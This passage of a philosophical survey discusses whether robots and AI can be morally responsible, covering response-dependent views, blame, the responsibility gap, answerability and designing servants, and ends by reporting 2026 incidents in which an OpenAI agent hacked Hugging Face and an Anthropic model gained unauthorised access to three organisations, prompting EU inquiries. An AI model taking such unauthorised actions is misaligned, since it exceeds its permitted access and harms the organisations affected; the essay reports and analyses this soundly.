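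Some philosophers see a closer connection between being responsible and being held responsible. Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, trace the disagreement to P. F. Strawson's 1962 essay "Freedom and Resentment". Before Strawson, philosophers commonly assumed that facts about a person's abilities settle whether she is responsible, and that others should hold her responsible only if she is. Strawson started instead from attitudes such as resentment and gratitude. On the "response-dependent" view that grew out of his essay, these attitudes make someone responsible.

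Champagne's story of the wrongly accused tourist counts against this view if any resentment is enough. Defenders usually answer that the resentment must also be fitting, meaning there is a reason to feel it towards this agent. The answer is sensible, but it brings back the dispute about design, because Hakli and Mäkelä can say that resentment does not fit an agent whose values came from engineers, while Talbert can say that it fits any agent who shows contempt for others.

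### What blame asks of people

Gogoshin (2021) argues in *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community* that ordinary blame requires much less of people than philosophers suppose. For example, a man promises to help a friend move house but stays in a sports bar to watch the end of a match. His friend finds out and resents him. The resentment is unpleasant for the man, which gives him a further reason to turn up next time, though he already knew that he should keep his promises. For blame to work this way, he only has to be sensitive to what other people feel and think about him.

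Gogoshin adds that people can rarely see one another's motives. They seldom ask someone who has behaved well why he did it, so a man who helps only to impress bystanders gets the same praise as a man who cares. People who explain their own bad behaviour often make up a justification afterwards. Praise and blame therefore mainly shape what people do, a process Gogoshin describes as "programming one another", and the behaviour tends to continue when nobody is there to reward it.

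The argument for robot responsibility then runs as follows:

1. A responsible agent is a fitting target of our practices of praise and blame.
2. Those practices reflect and cultivate only the capacity to behave reliably in line with moral norms.
3. A robot could have that capacity.
4. So a robot could be responsible.

Gogoshin does not think such a robot would be morally autonomous, but doubts that most responsible humans are either. This contradicts the design argument's first premise, that responsibility requires autonomy. Gogoshin also does not think that programming rules out responsibility. Blame programs people only weakly, so they can still change course, and a sufficiently complex robot might be able to change course despite its program too.

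The second step is the doubtful one, because blame depends on what people believe lies behind behaviour, even though they may often be wrong about it. An examiner sees only a candidate's answers, but she uses them to judge what he understands, and she will withdraw the mark if she learns that he copied. Similarly, the friend stops resenting the man if he learns that the man missed the move because he had a stroke in the bar, although the man's absence was just as inconvenient.

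Gogoshin holds that adults who consistently break moral norms lack the capacity that makes people responsible, even though others treat them as responsible. By the same standard, a care robot that had been gentle for years would be to blame for a single cruel act, but one that was cruel every day would not be to blame at all. This is hard to accept if the consistently cruel robot understands what it is doing and could stop.

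### Several ways of holding a machine responsible

Tigard also starts from the practice of holding people responsible, but divides it into parts. The division comes from the philosopher David Shoemaker, who distinguishes three kinds of responsibility:

- **Attributability:** the action expresses the agent's character.
- **Answerability:** the action reflects the agent's judgement about what there was reason to do.
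- **Accountability:** the action shows how much regard the agent has for other people.

As Gogoshin explains the proposal, a machine that lacks regard for others might still be responsible in one of the other two ways. The care robot's haste might express its settled priorities. The robot might also be able to explain why it put its schedule first, and to reconsider. People could then criticise its character and its judgement without accusing it of ill will.

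In *Artificial Agents in Natural Moral Communities* (2021), a reply to critics, Tigard says that AI is not close enough in kind to human beings to bear the same sorts of responsibility, but that human attitudes and practices can adapt to include it. Tigard notes that people already adapt them for companies, which they fine even though a company is unlikely to respond as a remorseful person would. The paper also warns that sanctions are less likely to work on an AI system that has become more intelligent than humans.

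Dividing responsibility in this way lets people say more exactly what a machine lacks, but it does not avoid the design argument. Hakli and Mäkelä would deny that the robot's haste expresses a character of its own, since its engineers supplied that character. But a dog's bad temper seems to belong to the dog even if a breeder selected for it. Nobody concludes that the dog is to blame, however, so this weak kind of attributability is not enough for moral responsibility.

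### Punishing a robot so that it corrects itself

The Gradient goes further and defends punishing robots. Its main example comes from Robert Sparrow, who imagines an autonomous military aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime. Sparrow thinks nobody would deserve punishment for the aircraft's attack. The programmers took care and warned of the risk, the commanding officer's orders did not determine the target, and the aircraft cannot suffer. Engineers might build one whose suffering mattered morally, but then sending it to war would no longer avoid risking someone who matters morally.

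The Gradient replies that a robot can deserve blame without being able to suffer. People blame a wrongdoer to mark an action as wrong and to have the wrongdoer acknowledge it. A robot with machine guilt, which works as error correction, could acknowledge a wrong by telling its critics what it had changed. It would need to be sensitive to moral considerations only in its own line of work. A military robot, for example, could be morally responsible for its choice of targets without knowing how to treat a student.

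Punishment could then add to what criticism achieves. People defend punishing humans on the grounds that it deters others, restores trust, expresses condemnation or teaches the offender. Disabling a robot to express condemnation could have some of these effects too, particularly if other robots learned from it. The Gradient accepts that this is not strictly punishment if punishment must, by definition, harm someone. But if people inflict pain on human offenders only because they can't get these benefits any other way, robots have the advantage of not needing the pain.

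The Gradient admits that engineers could build robots that correct themselves as soon as somebody tells them they did wrong. Punishing such a robot would not help it learn. It might still show the dead soldiers' side that the soldiers' lives mattered, but only if people on that side saw the robot as the wrongdoer.

There is some evidence that people would blame a robot. In an experiment that The Gradient describes, a robot called Robovie judged a game and insisted that players had found only five items when they had found at least seven. Afterwards, 65% of the players said Robovie was accountable to some degree, and none of them said the same of a vending machine. But the experimenters were secretly operating Robovie, so the players were annoyed at a robot that had not made the decision.

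### Is it fair, and is it blame?

Blaming the robot may seem unfair, because it did not choose the character it acts from. Gogoshin considers this worry about both humans and robots, and responds by giving up the idea that wrongdoers deserve to suffer. On this approach, the benefits of blame, such as better behaviour in future, justify it.

Benefits alone can't justify blaming a robot, though. Suppose a hospital finds that publicly sacking a nurse for an error she did not make frightens the rest of the staff into being more careful. The sacking is useful but plainly unjust. So anyone who defends blaming robots because it has good effects also has to show that it isn't unjust to the robot.

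Whether it is unfair to blame a robot depends partly on whether blame harms it. A reprimand can't harm a robot that has no feelings or interests, so it is no more unfair than swearing at a car. But the robot that Hakli and Mäkelä imagine can feel ashamed, and it could reasonably ask why it should suffer for a character that its engineers chose. A quick-tempered nurse could ask the same about a character shaped by her upbringing. The complaint about fairness, like the design argument, therefore works only if there is a relevant difference between the robot and the nurse.

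If designers remove a robot's capacity to suffer, blaming it becomes harmless but may no longer count as blame. Gogoshin discusses Dina Babushkina's worry that a robot cannot feel guilty, so nobody can forgive it. People who blamed it would be left in a "blame vacuum" and might look for a human scapegoat instead.

Gogoshin replies that an agent can be blameworthy even when there is no point in actively blaming it. Gogoshin adds that victims already face this problem with some people, such as those struggling with addiction or mental disorder, who may be unable to make amends. For these cases Gogoshin proposes "alternative accountability structures", meaning institutions that help the wrongdoer to put things right or do so on the wrongdoer's behalf. A hospital could apply this to its robots by paying for the patient's treatment, explaining what happened and apologising. That would meet many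 of the patient's needs, but a hospital could do the same after a lift failed, so these measures don't show that the robot was to blame.

A technician who repairs a robot by lowering the maximum force of its grip changes its behaviour without giving it a reason for anything. A manager who blames the robot for putting its schedule before a patient's pain gives it a reason that also applies to washing and feeding patients. If the robot understands the criticism and becomes less hurried in all of these tasks, the manager's criticism has worked much as it would on a nurse. If the reprimand only makes the robot less likely to repeat whatever movement came just before it, she has trained the robot rather than blamed it. Machine guilt could work in either way, depending on what the robot can now understand, and an engineer could have designed either kind of robot.

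### The responsibility gap

If the robot is not to blame, the patient may blame the people who built it, bought it or switched it on. In 2004 Andreas Matthias argued that there may be nobody to blame. In a passage quoted by Oimann and Tollon, he describes a growing class of machine actions over which no person has enough control to take responsibility, and calls these cases the responsibility gap.

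The problem arises because a learning machine's behaviour depends on what it encounters after it leaves the factory, so its makers and users seem to lack the control and knowledge that responsibility requires. *Instrumental Robots* (Köhler 2020) describes such a machine as independent enough to weaken people's responsibility for the harm it causes, but not capable enough to be responsible itself.

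The responsibility gap is in tension with the design argument, which excuses the robot because its engineers determined so much of what it does, whereas the gap excuses the engineers because they determined so little. Both could be right if the engineers fixed the robot's basic goal but not its particular actions. But the more the engineers influenced a given action, the harder it is for them to say that it was beyond their control. When a company builds a robot to push its painkiller on patients and plans for every obstacle, there is no gap, because the company is to blame. A gap is more likely when a robot does something nobody planned, such as breaking an arm, but the makers' plans also excuse the robot least in such cases.

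Even then, the makers may have controlled the risk. Oimann and Tollon report Johannes Himmelreich's argument that a military commander who sends out an autonomous weapon controls whether people face the danger, even though the commander may not control the particular harm it does. Similarly, a company that rewards its robots for speed and never tests them on frail patients has a good deal of control over how likely arms are to break, even though it can't control whose arm will break.

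Köhler looks for a familiar relationship that could explain why humans are responsible. Sven Nyholm had suggested collaboration, with the human supervising the machine. Köhler accepts that present-day AI acts under supervision but denies that it can work with people in the way collaboration requires. He instead compares the human to someone who uses an animal as an instrument. A man who lets an aggressive dog loose in a playground cannot excuse himself by saying that the dog chose whom to bite. The comparison is persuasive for present machines, which Köhler assumes lack some of the capacities for responsibility, but it less clearly applies to the robot in the design argument, which has all of them.

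In some cases nobody will have been careless. The Gradient discusses a comparison by Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller between robots and other engineered products. If engineers properly build a bridge to survive the worst rain in 500 years, and it falls in the worst rain in 1,000, no one is to blame. Some injuries by robots may be like this. The patient could still be entitled to compensation, and it isn't obvious that the lack of anyone to blame leaves anything missing. The Gradient objects that the comparison fails for a robot that makes its own moral choices, since good training does not settle whether a soldier who commits a war crime is to blame. That objection is fair, but it assumes that the robot can be responsible, in which case there is no gap in responsibility.

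Oimann and Tollon found no author who believes in the responsibility gap and also holds a response-dependent view. This makes sense, because someone who thinks human practices determine who is responsible will tend to treat a gap as a practical problem that people can solve by changing those practices. Defenders of the gap think no change in practice could give engineers control they did not have.

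### Too many people to answer

Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, argues that when AI causes harm, the difficulty is not that nobody is responsible but that a great many people are. Kiener means responsibility as answerability, the position of someone who can properly be asked to explain and justify what she did. On Kiener's account, a person is answerable for a harm if

1. she caused it or contributed to it, and
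2. she had an obligation to guard against that kind of harm.

She need not have been at fault. Kiener's model is Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through sheer bad luck. He would be callous to tell the parents that the death has nothing to do with him. He owes them an answer, even if he can only say that he took every care and could not have prevented it.

Kiener then imagines a self-driving car. Carol designed its software, which makes the car speed up when the road looks clear but sometimes mistakes a gap in fog for a clear road. Dan, the owner, fitted fuel-efficient tyres that grip badly in the wet. One foggy day the car speeds up, the tyres slip and it crashes. Neither Carol's software nor Dan's tyres would have caused the crash alone, but both contributed, so both Carol and Dan must answer for it. So must any testers, interface designers and safety consultants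 who contributed. Someone whose mistake did not actually contribute does not have to answer for the crash. If Dan's settings cause a crash that a fault in Carol's backup system would otherwise have caused, only Dan has to answer for it.

When many people are responsible, it is impractical to demand answers from everyone, and it seems unjust to pick out a few. Kiener suggests that people can help by volunteering to take responsibility, since this gives others permission to hold them answerable without treating them arbitrarily.

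Kiener is surely right that the lorry driver owes the parents something. But the driver is not to blame, so many people could be answerable for a harm without anyone being to blame for it. Kiener asks in response why anyone would need more than a fair system in which people explain themselves. If their explanations reveal that somebody was at fault, blame may still be appropriate. The remaining gap then consists of cases where nobody was at fault but people still want to blame someone, and that wish may not deserve to be satisfied.

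Neither of Kiener's conditions concerns how an agent acquired its character. Kiener applies them to people, but the robot that Hakli and Mäkelä imagine could contribute to an injury, have a nurse's duty to protect patients and give its reasons for what it did. So it would seem answerable for the broken arm, even if the design argument showed that it was not to blame.

### Does the designer's guilt lessen the agent's?

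The makers can be more to blame without the robot being less to blame, because blame is not a fixed sum to be divided among them. Compensation is divided in this way. If a court awards the patient €90,000 and the manufacturer pays €60,000 of it, the hospital owes at most €30,000. Kiener quotes Michael Zimmerman's point that being fully responsible is not the same as being solely responsible. If two assassins shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed him, each is fully responsible for the murder, even though the other also shot him.

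The same applies to Diana and Ernie, the man she designed. Suppose he cheats a widow out of her savings, as Diana intended. Diana is to blame for bringing this about, but it does not follow that Ernie is less to blame, unless what she did to him took away something that responsibility requires. The fact that she is to blame is no evidence that it did.

If someone had threatened to destroy a city unless Diana created a man who would cheat the widow, she would have a good excuse for making the same zygote with the same intention. It would be strange if her excuse made Ernie more to blame, since the threat would make no difference to his character, his abilities or his reasons for cheating. So if Ernie has an excuse, it must come from the way Diana made him and not from her guilt.

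Kiener cites a principle from Kaiserman that supports this. According to this principle, how responsible someone is for an outcome depends entirely on facts about that person, the outcome and the relation between them. Diana's guilt is not one of these facts, but how Ernie came into existence may well be, so the principle does not refute the design argument.

Diana's part in the events might reduce Ernie's share of responsibility if, as Sara Bernstein holds, people are responsible in proportion to their causal contribution. Kiener explains that the size of a contribution depends on the theory of causation. Two assassins might fire bullets that are each enough to kill, or bullets that kill only together. If causing something means transferring energy to it, each assassin contributes less in the second case. If it means making a difference, each contributes more in the second case, because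 the victim would have lived if either had not fired. The widow would have kept her savings if either Diana or Ernie had acted differently, so on a difference-making theory, Diana's involvement gives no reason to think that Ernie contributed less.

The care robot's makers could therefore be to blame for rewarding speed, and the robot for gripping the patient's arm. If the robot is excused, its makers are not automatically to blame, since they might have taken every reasonable precaution.

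### Designing someone to serve

Makers can also do wrong in how they design an agent, even if it never harms anyone. Chomanski and Musiał argue that designing a person to want to serve is itself manipulative. Gudmunsen discusses both in connection with artificial servants. In Chomanski's view, designing such servants disregards their ability to reason about what to do with their lives.

A manufacturer might answer that such a servant loves her work and would not exist without the design. But Beth also loved the life the brainwashers gave her. The wrong done to the servant is less obvious because she, unlike Beth, had no earlier values to override. Still, the manufacturer knows that she will be able to think about how to live, and designs her so that her thinking will reach the answer that suits its customers. Parents who tried to do this to a child would show her a similar lack of respect.

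But a wrong done to the servant need not excuse what she does later. Suppose her employer injures a cyclist, drives away and asks her to lie to the police. If she can weigh the cyclist's claims against her wish to please, and can refuse, she is to blame if she lies, however badly her makers treated her. If her love of service leaves her unable to take the cyclist's claims seriously, she may have an excuse. Her makers would then have wronged her and also created someone who would help with almost any crime.

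### Whom regulators approached in 2026

In the summer of 2026, one of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, another AI company, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three other organisations. The European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the EU's AI Act for general-purpose models, responded by requesting information from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how people use the models. The office had decided that the documents the companies volunteered were insufficient.

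The Commission was still assessing the companies' replies in early December. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that it could open formal investigations that month and that fines could reach 3% of yearly sales. It is uncertain whether the law covers the incidents. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about how far the AI Act reaches.

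The regulators therefore approached the companies, not the agents. A request for information resembles the demand for an answer that Kiener describes, because the AI Office can make it before deciding whether anyone was at fault. Addressing the company also avoids having to choose among the hundreds of people who may have contributed to a model. But the regulators' choice is not evidence that an AI agent could never be responsible. They would have good reason to question the company even if the agent were fully to blame, just as an employer may have to answer for an employee's actions at work without the employee being any less guilty.
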